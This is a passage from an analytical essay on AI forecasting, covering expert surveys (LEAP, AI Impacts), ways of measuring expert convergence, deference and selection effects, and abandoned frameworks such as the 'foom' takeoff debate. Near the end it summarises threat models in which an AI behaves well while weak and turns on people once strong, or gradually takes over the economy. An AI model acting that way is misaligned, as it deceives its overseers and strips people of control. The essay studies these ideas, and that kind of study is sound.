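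The best protection is to register forecasters and questions in advance, then grade everyone, including those who did badly. The organisers should also set the grading rule in advance and choose graders who don't know the forecasters. If that is no longer possible, they can test the successful forecasters again. Of the 31 lucky guessers, only about one would get another five right. AI 2027 was partly a test of this kind, because Kokotajlo was already known for his first scenario and people were watching before the results came in. He did reasonably well, but he and his co-authors did most of the grading.

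Language models might eventually help by finding and grading forgotten predictions. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* tested this with OpenAI's o3-mini. A human reader accepted 23 of the 29 predictions the model listed, and the model found two that the reader had missed. But its correctness scores differed from the reader's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, partly because it couldn't search the web. It also graded a prediction for 2030, although that year had not yet arrived.

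### Being right for the wrong reasons

Kokotajlo predicted that by about 2025 companies would have AI agents that could browse the internet, work on their own for long periods and talk to their users. He was right about this but, as he told Collier, wrong about how it would happen. He thought developers would train language models to play games, first Diplomacy and then many others, and that the skill of pursuing a goal would carry over to practical work. Developers instead trained the models on mathematics, programming and web research.

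His story correctly predicted that AI agents would arrive, but a strategist also needs to know what to watch for, and the story was misleading about that. In it, useful assistants arrive a year after AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts. An AI system called Cicero played it well in late 2022, so an official who used the story in 2021 to decide when to prepare for agents would have expected them by the end of 2023, about two years too early. She might then have concluded that agents were a false alarm, just as developers were starting to train them in a different way.

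She would have done better with his more general argument, which doesn't depend on games. He expected developers to turn models that predict text into chatbots, then let the chatbots write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and then have several models check each other's work. Those steps happened roughly in that order.

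## Repeated surveys and whether experts have moved closer together

Scenarios and models show what one person or a small team believed. Repeated surveys cover hundreds of people and can show whether experts' opinions have moved closer together. This may be a sign that experts are learning from the same evidence, although people can also agree on something false.

### Measuring convergence

The median forecast can shift without experts moving closer together. The table shows invented dates for human-level AI from five experts in 2020, and two ways they might answer in 2025.

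| | Dates given | Median | Earliest to latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2020** | 2040, 2050, 2060, 2070, 2080 | 2060 | 40 years |
| **2025, first case** | 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060, 2070 | 2050 | 40 years |
| **2025, second case** | 2050, 2055, 2060, 2065, 2070 | 2060 | 20 years |

If every expert's forecast has moved ten years earlier since 2020, the experts disagree as much as they did then. Disagreement can also halve while the median stays the same. Researchers often measure disagreement in surveys with the interquartile range, which runs from the answer a quarter of the way up the ranked list to the answer three-quarters of the way up, because a few extreme answers hardly affect it.

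Researchers can also measure the gap between the averages of two groups, such as experts and superforecasters. This gap can close while people within each group come to disagree more. It can also be close to zero from the start, even when people within each group disagree widely.

A third measure needs experts to give a range rather than a single number. It splits the total variance of their forecasts in two:

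total variance = average variance of each expert's own forecast + variance between the experts' mean forecasts

The first term measures how unsure each expert is, and the second measures how much they disagree. If one expert thinks people will use AI in 10% of working hours and another thinks 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, the terms are 25 and 100, so disagreement makes up 80% of the total. If both experts become less sure and their standard deviations double, the first term rises to 100 and disagreement's share falls to 50%. Their estimates are still 20 points apart, so a falling share isn't enough to show that experts have moved closer together.

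### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It sends monthly surveys to computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, as well as about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the American public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three waves, which had 339 experts. Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%.

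To get these figures, the researchers asked each expert for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their forecast, fitted a curve through those points and averaged everyone's curves. The split therefore depends partly on what the researchers assumed about the extremes. The experts also disagreed in their median forecasts, which don't depend on that assumption. The typical expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, but a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more.

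The averaged forecast for working hours in 2030 had a standard deviation of 22 points. Disagreement between experts accounted for 47% of the variance, which is equivalent to standard deviations of about 15 points for disagreement and 16 for individual uncertainty. For the end of 2025, disagreement was only about 3 points. Experts made both forecasts in the same survey, so the difference shows that they disagreed more about later years, not that their views moved apart over time.

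Nearly all of the disagreement about AI was within professions. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups.

The best evidence about change so far comes from a question that the Forecasting Research Institute asked in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. The question uses forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Participants gave a probability for each level that AI might reach by 2040, and the institute used these probabilities to calculate an expected level. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the averages for people who answered both times.

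| Group | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Over nine months, the views of experts and superforecasters converged, but both groups diverged from the public. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap with the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 for experts and from 0.32 to 0.64 for superforecasters.

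The narrowing between experts and superforecasters may also be luck. The two groups had 264 members who answered both times, about two-thirds of the total. Roughly a quarter of participants moved by more than one level, which suggests that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.9. If 60 of the 264 were superforecasters, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' changes is:

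0.9 × √(1/60 + 1/204) ≈ 0.13

The actual difference was 0.19, or about one and a half standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven.

Averages can't show whether the experts moved closer to each other. The share who thought level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%, which hints that they did, but this counts only each person's favourite level, and the other 47% might have been further apart than before. Among all participants, 15% raised their expected level by more than one and 11% lowered it by more than one. These changes would narrow the spread if the people who came down had started high and the people who went up had started low. But some of them were probably just inconsistent. People who give an unusually high answer partly by accident will tend to give a lower one next time, while others give accidental high answers in their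 place, so the spread stays the same. Comparing the standard deviation of the participants' expected levels in each wave would settle the question.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI's achievements lower probabilities than experts did, but they are no longer consistently the more cautious group. If a majority of the panel ever agrees that artificial general intelligence exists, the median superforecaster expects this in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The superforecasters also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030. The 2022 tournament had different participants and questions, so this is only weak evidence that either group has changed its mind.

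In the 2026 wave, almost no gap remained between experts, superforecasters and the public on one question, which asked how long a software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours, 3.5 hours and 3 hours, respectively. Before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, so all three forecasts may turn out to be too low.

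People can also agree on a number for opposite reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey wave from late 2025 in which experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar forecasts. Yet some participants attributed the high valuations of AI companies and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would soon earn those companies far more money. An investor or a government would act very differently depending on which explanation was right.

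Two more waves have followed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is closer to strategy than most of the earlier waves. It asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert puts this at 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if progress is rapid. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the other wave, which was about benefits. Neither report compares its answers with earlier ones, but the questions about risk are well worth repeating, because asking about slow and rapid progress separately distinguishes disagreement about the danger from disagreement about the pace.

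### A disputed question

LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human programmer and develops cures for cancer. The first version of Murphy and colleagues' report stated that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But the survey had asked what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was.

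The blogger titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, shows why the two questions have different answers. An expert might think that rapid progress is 20% likely, that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it happened, and that 15% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. The institute scores answers by their squared error, so her best answer is the share she expects on average:

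0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%

Another expert might be certain that progress will be slow but expect 30% of the panel to misjudge it. He would give the same answer as she does, so nobody could tell from it what either of them believes about AI.

The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and titotal suspects that many participants answered as though it had asked for a probability. At least one superforecaster admitted that he had. The reader who first spotted the problem also complained that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher. Participants who expected less than that had no scenario to choose.

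The institute's researchers replied that they wanted a question they could score in 2030, when people might still be arguing about how fast AI had progressed, and that their main findings had plenty of other support. Both points are fair. In the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". But the researchers couldn't correct the answers, which probably mix responses to two different questions.

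This will make it hard to compare the first wave with later ones. Suppose the institute keeps the wording, and the expert in the example, who carelessly answered 20% in 2025, reads it properly the next time and answers 30%. Her answer has gone up by half even though her opinion of AI hasn't changed. If the institute asks directly for a probability instead, as titotal recommends, participants will understand the question better, but the old answers will be useless for comparison. The institute could give the old wording to a random half of the panel and the new wording to the other half. The difference between the halves would show how much of any change comes from the wording.

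Small changes in the background information shown to participants can also affect their forecasts. In the question about working hours, participants saw a current figure of 2%, taken from an early draft of a study whose later version gives a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If a future wave shows the higher figure, forecasts may rise simply because people tend to start from the number they see.

### The AI Impacts surveys

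AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has been surveying AI researchers for longer. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of that year's questions were identical to those used in 2016 and 2022. One question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the researchers as a group thought there was an even chance of this by 2061, and in 2022 by 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the date moved to 2047 in the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date had moved to 2042.

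The forecast date moved by two years between 2016 and 2022, and then by twelve years between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers' reasoning is unlikely to have improved that much in a year, so most of the change probably came from new evidence or from a change in who answered.

Unlike LEAP, these surveys don't follow the same people. The first two invited authors from two large machine learning conferences, and later ones added authors from four other venues. For the fourth survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies (about 10%) and used 1,580 of them. The field has also grown quickly. If 1,000 researchers expect human-level AI in 2060 and another 2,000 join them who expect it in 2040, the median falls by 20 years without anybody changing their mind.

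Some people have also been leaving the sample. The survey's organisers think it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues AI Impacts recruits from. If those researchers expect advanced AI sooner than others do, the true shift since 2016 is larger than the surveys suggest. Other biases may have the opposite effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

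The surveys also contain a useful test of consistency. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task, and others when every occupation will be fully automatable. The two dates are decades apart, although they should be fairly close because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap | Years until each date | Ratio |
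|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years | 37 and 142 | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 24 and 93 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 18 and 74 | 4.1 |

(The 2023 paper's own comparison implies 2060 rather than 2059 for the 2022 survey, which makes almost no difference.)

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations has nearly halved in years, but researchers are no more consistent in proportion. In all three surveys, the expected wait for full automation of occupations was about four times as long as the wait for tasks. The gap shrank because both waits became shorter. Disagreement between people can shrink in the same way. If one expert expects human-level AI in ten years and another in 40, and they later say five and 20, they are half as far apart in years, but one still expects to wait four times as long as the other.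 Anyone measuring convergence in dates should therefore check the ratio as well.

The organisers say it is unclear why the two questions get such different answers. Respondents may think of an occupation as more than its tasks, or may be imagining the laws and customs that keep people in their jobs. The choice of question changes the date by 56 years, more than the 19 years by which the answer to the first question changed over eight years of progress in AI.

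The surveys also asked for the chance that AI will lead to human extinction or to a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. This doubling may reflect only a small shift in opinion, because people mostly answer such questions with round numbers. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If a few per cent of respondents had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

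The researchers disagreed about the risk in 2024. Almost half gave it less than 10%, and 26% gave it at least 25%. The mean for the general version of the question was 18.3%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high numbers.

Comparing surveys by different organisations is riskier still. Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll, the AI Impacts surveys and LEAP asked different people about different definitions, so comparisons between them mean little. In the earlier poll, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. Taken at face value, a comparison with the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 would suggest that expert opinion had stood still for a decade, while a comparison with the 2016 AI Impacts survey would suggest that experts had suddenly become more sceptical.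 LEAP's 2026 estimate of 2050 would suggest that they have become more sceptical again since 2024.

### People who work on strategy and safety

Most researchers surveyed by AI Impacts don't work on what should be done about advanced AI. Answers from people who do would be more relevant, especially on which risks matter most and which measures would reduce them.

LEAP includes some of these people. Of its experts, 119 work on AI policy, a few of them at AI strategy organisations, and the institute can track their answers separately. In the first three waves, their forecasts hardly differed from those of other experts. But LEAP's questions are mostly about what will happen. For example, the median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts who agree on that forecast could still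 disagree about whether governments should impose such a restriction.

A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology comes closer because it covered priorities. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that 272 researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers.

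When the experts were asked for their three greatest concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose the centralisation of power and 22.1% chose disinformation. Two other risks got 21.6% each. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have got about 12.5%, so the most popular choice got only about twice the share expected by chance.

These percentages also give a rough measure of how much two experts agreed. If a share p of the experts named a particular risk, the chance that two randomly chosen experts both named it is about p². Adding this up over all 24 risks gives the average number of risks that two experts had in common. Only five of the percentages were published, but they limit the total to between about 0.45 and 0.66. It would be 0.375 if experts chose at random and 3 if they all named the same three risks.

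The experts may have disagreed less than this suggests. They judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, and the study's definition of a catastrophe was broad enough to include $100 billion in losses. When so many risks look serious, two people with nearly the same estimates can easily rank them differently. A single study also can't show whether experts are converging. Changes between its rounds would mostly reflect experts reading each other's arguments over a few weeks, so the researchers would need to ask about the same 24 risks again in a few years.

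Researchers could measure disagreement about advice more directly by asking the same strategists every two years to divide an imaginary $100 million between technical safety research, policy work and computer security. If one chose $60 million, $30 million and $10 million, and another chose $30 million, $30 million and $40 million, they would be $30 million apart, the amount one would have to move to match the other. If the average gap between pairs fell over time, strategists would be coming closer together on what to do, even if their forecasts still differed. The researchers would also have to ask for reasons, since strategists who depend on the same large funder might be copying its priorities.

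## When agreement among experts is a sign of better judgement

Surveys suggest that experts and superforecasters moved slightly closer together on AI between 2025 and 2026. Whether such a change is a sign of better judgement depends on why it happened.

### Why agreement can be strong evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, his theorem covers a majority vote between two answers, and assumes that the voters are competent and independent. In the theorem's simplest form, this means that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

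Suppose each expert has a 60% chance of being right about whether AI progress will be gradual. The majority will be right about 75% of the time with 11 such experts, and about 98% of the time with 101.

The size of the majority matters too. These experts are 1.5 times as likely to say "gradual" if that is the right answer as if it is wrong, so each vote by which "gradual" leads multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the odds start even, a vote of six to five makes "gradual" 60% likely. A vote of nine to two makes it about 94% likely, because a lead of seven votes multiplies the odds by 1.5⁷, or about 17.

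Better judgement also tends to produce agreement. If the experts' chance of being right rises from 60% to 80%, the share who answer correctly will rise by the same amount on average. But if their chance of being right falls from 40% to 20%, they will converge just as much on the wrong answer. The two cases look the same until someone can grade the answers.

### Shared errors

Experts are rarely independent. If their errors are correlated, a large group is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent experts:

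effective number of independent voices = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of experts and r is the correlation between any two experts' errors. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is about 3.3. Adding another 900 experts would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. (The formula is for averages of numerical forecasts and applies only roughly to votes.)

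Suppose 100 experts forecast when human-level AI will arrive, and each is typically off by 15 years.

| Correlation of errors | Effective number | Spread of forecasts | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15 years | 1.5 years |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 12.5 years | 8.3 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 6.7 years | 13.4 years |

If the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the forecasts move much closer together but their average becomes five years less accurate, even though each expert is as accurate as before. Someone who measured only the spread would see the experts converge but miss the loss of accuracy.

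Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are in fundamental tension. This tension could arise among experts on AI. They are competent partly because they have read the same research and learned the same methods, which can also give them the same blind spots.

Researchers can estimate how correlated experts' errors are by checking how often the experts were wrong in the same direction on forecasts that have resolved. They would need many unrelated questions.

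### How opinions converge without better judgement

People without time to study a question often adopt the view of someone who has. Boaz Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, discusses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's example of a group that blindly follows a guru. The group's agreement is no better evidence than the guru's opinion alone.

Some people who think about AI defer to others. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites that host much of the discussion of AI risk, answered a survey about whom they relied on most for their views on when advanced AI will arrive. *Deference on AI timelines* reports that the answers were more varied, and that more people had formed their own view, than its author expected. But the author suspected that some of the people named less often were themselves relying on those named more often. Anyone could respond,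 and people with their own views may have been keener to do so. Both problems would make deference look rarer than it is.

The post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* includes a sample statement from someone who defers to Ajeya Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. Anyone who adopted her 2020 forecast also adopted its estimate of algorithmic progress, which was far too low. If a hundred people had done this, they would all have made the same mistake, and their agreement might have reassured them that they were right.

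Deference can still make sense for each expert. Suppose the 100 experts in the table have errors with a correlation of 0.3, and all of them copy a leader who is typically off by ten years. Each expert's typical error falls from 15 years to ten, but the typical error of the group's average rises from 8.3 years to ten.

To detect deference, researchers could watch what happens when a leading expert changes her mind. If other experts soon move their forecasts the same way but can't name any new evidence or argument, they were probably following her. Researchers could also ask experts whose judgement they rely on, then ask those people the same question. This might reveal circles in which A trusts B, B trusts C and C trusts A.

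Even people who think for themselves may have started from the same few books. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of today's most prominent alignment researchers say Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, helped them decide to join the field. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* describes its writer joining a local group of effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible), reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, and taking an introductory course. The writer still found it hard to voice an honest opinion, and had no clear idea why other people thought AI safety was important.

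The best way to test whether experts agree only because they read the same books is to ask people who learned about AI in other ways, such as specialists in computer security or arms control. If they reach the same conclusion without having read those books, the books can't fully explain the agreement.

Agreement can also rise because people who disagree leave or never join. The economist Philip Trammell illustrates this in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* with the claim that AI safety is the best use of charitable money. Suppose 1,000 people hear a five-step argument for that claim, and at each step 30% of those remaining are unconvinced and lose interest. The 168 people who reach the end (1,000 × 0.7⁵) all agree, and they know the argument better than any of the 832 who left, so they can easily conclude that their critics haven't studied it properly. This would happen whether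 or not the argument was sound.

Selection doesn't show that the remaining people are wrong, though. People who doubt that bacteria cause disease seldom become microbiologists, but microbiologists are still right that they do. Researchers could measure how much selection matters by recording people's opinions when they enter the field and continuing to survey those who leave. They could also pay outsiders to study the whole argument. The 2022 tournament did something similar, and the superforecasters hardly changed their minds, so the experts' greater concern probably didn't come just from having heard the arguments.

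Finally, experts may agree because they have all seen the same new evidence. If an AI system starts doing most of a software company's work, careful and careless thinkers will soon agree that AI can write software. They will be right, but their agreement won't show how well they reason.

To tell whether experts agree more because of new evidence rather than better judgement, researchers can compare agreement on questions that recent events bear on with agreement on questions they don't. If strategists converge on how fast AI is improving but remain as divided as before on whether one project should have a long lead, new evidence is the likely cause. It is also the likely cause if newcomers converge as much as people who have worked on strategy for years.

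### When a consensus reflects knowledge

Miller argues that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. That requires ruling out luck, shared bias and a deliberate show of unity. Leading geneticists put on such a show in 1956, when they signed a report for the US National Academy of Sciences on the effects of atomic radiation although they disagreed strongly about what doses were safe. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty. AI safety researchers could be tempted to hide their disagreements for similar reasons.

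The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argues in *The epistemic significance of consensus* (2003) that knowledge is the best explanation for a group's agreement if nobody forced the members to agree, the group is large, and its members are too varied for a common interest or bias to explain their agreement. He also argues that agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for presuming that a group has knowledge.

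But different biases can push people towards the same mistake, as another philosopher, Miriam Solomon, points out. In Miller's example, experts believed for about 30 years from the mid-1950s that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. Three largely unrelated influences together sustained this false theory. An eminent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory that bacteria were responsible. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. And drug companies had little reason to support a theory that would replace years of antacids with a single course of antibiotics.

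Miller therefore proposes three conditions, which a group can meet to varying degrees. Its members must share an understanding of what they agree on, including what counts as evidence. Several different lines of evidence must seem to support the conclusion. The members must also be socially diverse, with different backgrounds and interests.

Experts on AI have trouble with all three. The dates AI researchers give for the automation of every task and for the automation of every occupation are decades apart, so two people who both expect "human-level AI" by 2040 may be predicting different things. The evidence about how much AI is speeding up research is mixed.

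Miller illustrates the need for diversity among experts with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Many kinds of study support it, but tobacco companies helped pay for all of them. Similarly, staff at AI companies have a financial interest in believing that AI will soon be very powerful, and many safety organisations depend on the same few funders. Agreement between these groups would be more convincing if academics and officials with no stake in either also agreed.

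Experts can be diverse without working in isolation, however. Miller objects to Goldman's emphasis on independent routes to a belief, because people who criticise each other's arguments and divide up the work often reach better conclusions than people working alone. Experts on AI shouldn't avoid talking to each other just to keep their errors uncorrelated. They could record their own estimates before a discussion and their revised estimates afterwards.

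### The test case of philosophy

Philosophers also seldom find out whether they were right. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), David Chalmers measures progress by "collective convergence to the truth", which happens when more of a field's members agree on the right answers than before. He accepts that there are other kinds of progress, such as better arguments and new ideas. But he thinks a divided community can't collectively know an answer, even if some of its members do.

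He measures convergence on the questions that people considered important at the start of a period. The questions considered important at the end are mostly ones still in dispute, so using those would leave out many that people had come to agree on. Anyone measuring convergence in AI strategy since 2015 should likewise use the questions that people considered important in 2015.

By this measure, philosophy does much worse than mathematics. David Hilbert listed 23 problems in 1900, and mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the questions in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. Chalmers also cites the PhilPapers Survey of 2009, in which 931 philosophers from 99 leading departments answered 30 questions. On 23 of those questions, no answer reached 60% support.

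Chalmers wrote that a proper test would need surveys at regular intervals. He and David Bourget repeated the 2009 survey in 2020, asking the same 30 questions and adding others. In comparable departments, the largest change in support for any answer, relative to its rivals, was 7.5 percentage points. The ten largest changes were on nine questions. Opinion moved towards the most popular answer from 2009 on three of these questions and away from it on the other six. Philosophers as a whole therefore showed no clear sign of converging.

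Among people who answered both surveys, most changes were under two points. Some changes in the departments came from new people. For instance, people who answered both surveys moved slightly away from the view that we can know some things without experience, while the rest of their profession moved towards it.

The survey also shows why agreement among specialists can be misleading. In 2020, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. We can't tell from the figures alone whether this is because the specialists know the best arguments or because people who already believed in God were more likely to choose the subject.

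This test is inconclusive because eleven years is a short time in philosophy and a smaller share of invited philosophers took part the second time (27%, down from 47%). In 2020, 42% of respondents thought philosophy had made a lot of progress and 47% a little, though they may have overrated their own field.

Chalmers attributes the lack of convergence in philosophy to weak arguments. Opponents can usually reject a premise easily, so arguments lead to "sophisticated disagreement", in which each side learns what else it must believe to keep its position. The same is probably true of much of AI strategy. An argument against racing to build advanced AI may assume that rivals would slow down too, and anyone who favours racing can deny that. Experts may therefore come to agree on questions that events can settle, such as the pace of progress, but still disagree about what to do.

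According to *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), some philosophers now respond to the lack of consensus by saying that their questions have no true answers, or that finding the answers isn't a primary goal. People working on AI strategy can't reasonably do that, because somebody has to decide whether to release the next system.

### When better thinking increases disagreement

People who agree on a conclusion may not realize that they disagree about the reasons for it. For example, two strategists might both give AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2040, but for different reasons.

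| | Chance that advanced AI arrives by 2040 | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First strategist** | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| **Second strategist** | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |

Two experts seem to agree until somebody asks them to break down their estimates. If new evidence then convinces both that advanced AI will certainly arrive by 2040, their overall estimates become 50% and 12.5%. They now disagree far more than before, even though both responded rationally to the same evidence.

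Some philosophers value disagreement as a tool of inquiry. John Stuart Mill argued that people need dissent to correct their mistaken views and justify their correct ones. Solomon thinks scientists should all accept one theory only if it accounts for every empirical success. Otherwise, the support for each theory should roughly match its successes. By her standard, if one theory of AI progress correctly predicted the growth of computing power and a rival correctly predicted which abilities came first, experts should stay divided.

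But if growing agreement and growing disagreement both count as improvement, neither can serve as an indicator unless researchers say in advance which they expect and why. Disagreement that comes from better thinking should also look different from a quarrel between rival camps. The two strategists can say exactly which estimates they disagree about and can describe each other's positions accurately. Members of rival camps are more likely to disagree about everything, including questions that have little to do with each other.

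### When convergence would count

Researchers could treat agreement among experts as a sign of better judgement only if they began collecting evidence before the experts agreed. They would fix the questions and define the terms at the start, recruit people with different training, employers and funders, and keep surveying those who left the field. Participants would answer before seeing each other's views, give their reasons and name anyone they had relied on.

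Some of the questions should be unlikely to resolve soon, so that agreement on them can't simply come from the news. Others should resolve within a few years. If the people who converged also became more accurate on those, compared with a simple baseline, a shared mistake would be a much less likely explanation for their agreement.

These precautions would make convergence much stronger evidence of better judgement. Suppose a researcher thinks strategists' judgement is equally likely to have improved or not, and that better judgement would lead to convergence 70% of the time. If deference, selection and new evidence would produce the same convergence half the time even without better judgement, observing it should raise her confidence that judgement has improved only from 50% to 58%. If the precautions cut that half to 10%, it should raise her confidence to 88%.

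## Theories about advanced AI that were given up

Experts can also make progress by giving up bad theories. Advice about AI usually rests on a framework, a set of connected assumptions about how advanced AI will arrive. Three of the frameworks behind early advice have lost much of their support. In one, a single program suddenly improves itself far beyond everything else. In another, developers stay safe by building tools instead of agents. In the third, programmers write down a goal and the machine follows it too literally.

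### A sudden, local takeoff

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a shared blog about how advanced AI would arrive. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected that an AI good enough at AI research would improve its own program, then use the better version to find further improvements. He called this "foom" and expected it to take weeks or hours rather than years, and to be local, meaning one project would leave the rest of the world behind.

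Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares an AI that uses its intelligence to improve itself with an investor who reinvests the interest from a bond. An investor who spends the interest gets the same amount every year, while one who reinvests it gets exponentially richer. Yudkowsky thought that such an AI would either run out of improvements quickly or its intelligence would grow explosively. Steady growth would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

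A simple equation shows the idea:

growth per year = m × yᵏ

Here y is the AI's capability, m sets the pace, and k measures how much capability helps to produce more capability. If y and m both start at 1 and k is 0.5, capability reaches 36 times its starting level after ten years, and its percentage growth keeps falling. If k is 1, percentage growth is steady and capability reaches about 22,000 times its starting level after ten years. If k is 1.5, capability becomes infinite after two years.

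But an explosion in this sense doesn't have to be sudden. One reader objected that m could take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast explosions from slow ones. If k is 1.1 and growth starts at 5% a year, the explosion takes 200 years. Yudkowsky didn't think anybody could predict the path numerically, and in a 2013 technical report he treated the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

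Hanson based his main objection on the history of tools. In the 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it never got far ahead of other groups, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. He also thought that shared standards and leaked information would keep competitors close together.

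By the end of the debate, it was hard to say what would refute Yudkowsky. Hanson took him to mean that an AI could go from unimportant to ruling the world in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that an AI might need years to reach the critical point, and that a two-year foom would still support his argument. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but not unprecedented.

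Much of the advice about AI depended on how quickly it would improve. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) examines the argument in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom assumed that AI would probably improve in a sudden jump, and three of his claims relied on this: one AI could become powerful enough to overrule everybody else; developers couldn't learn to make AI safe by trial and error; and an AI might behave well while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong, before any weaker system had tried the same thing and been caught.

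Anyone who accepted all this had good reason to work out a theory of safe AI before the first advanced system existed, and MIRI tried to do so. Hanson approved of somebody working on it, but he feared that overestimating the chance of a sudden takeoff would draw attention away from other important scenarios. He also asked whether most of the thinking could wait until the problem appeared.

### Who dropped it, and why

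By 2019 several prominent arguments for worrying about AI no longer depended on a sudden jump. Adamczewski credits one to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and to Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who argued that even if progress is gradual, AI systems with the wrong goals could slowly take over the economy and leave human values with little influence. That argument depends on a gap between AI and people, whereas Bostrom's depended on a gap between the best AI and the next best. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that wears away what people value, none of which requires a jump either.

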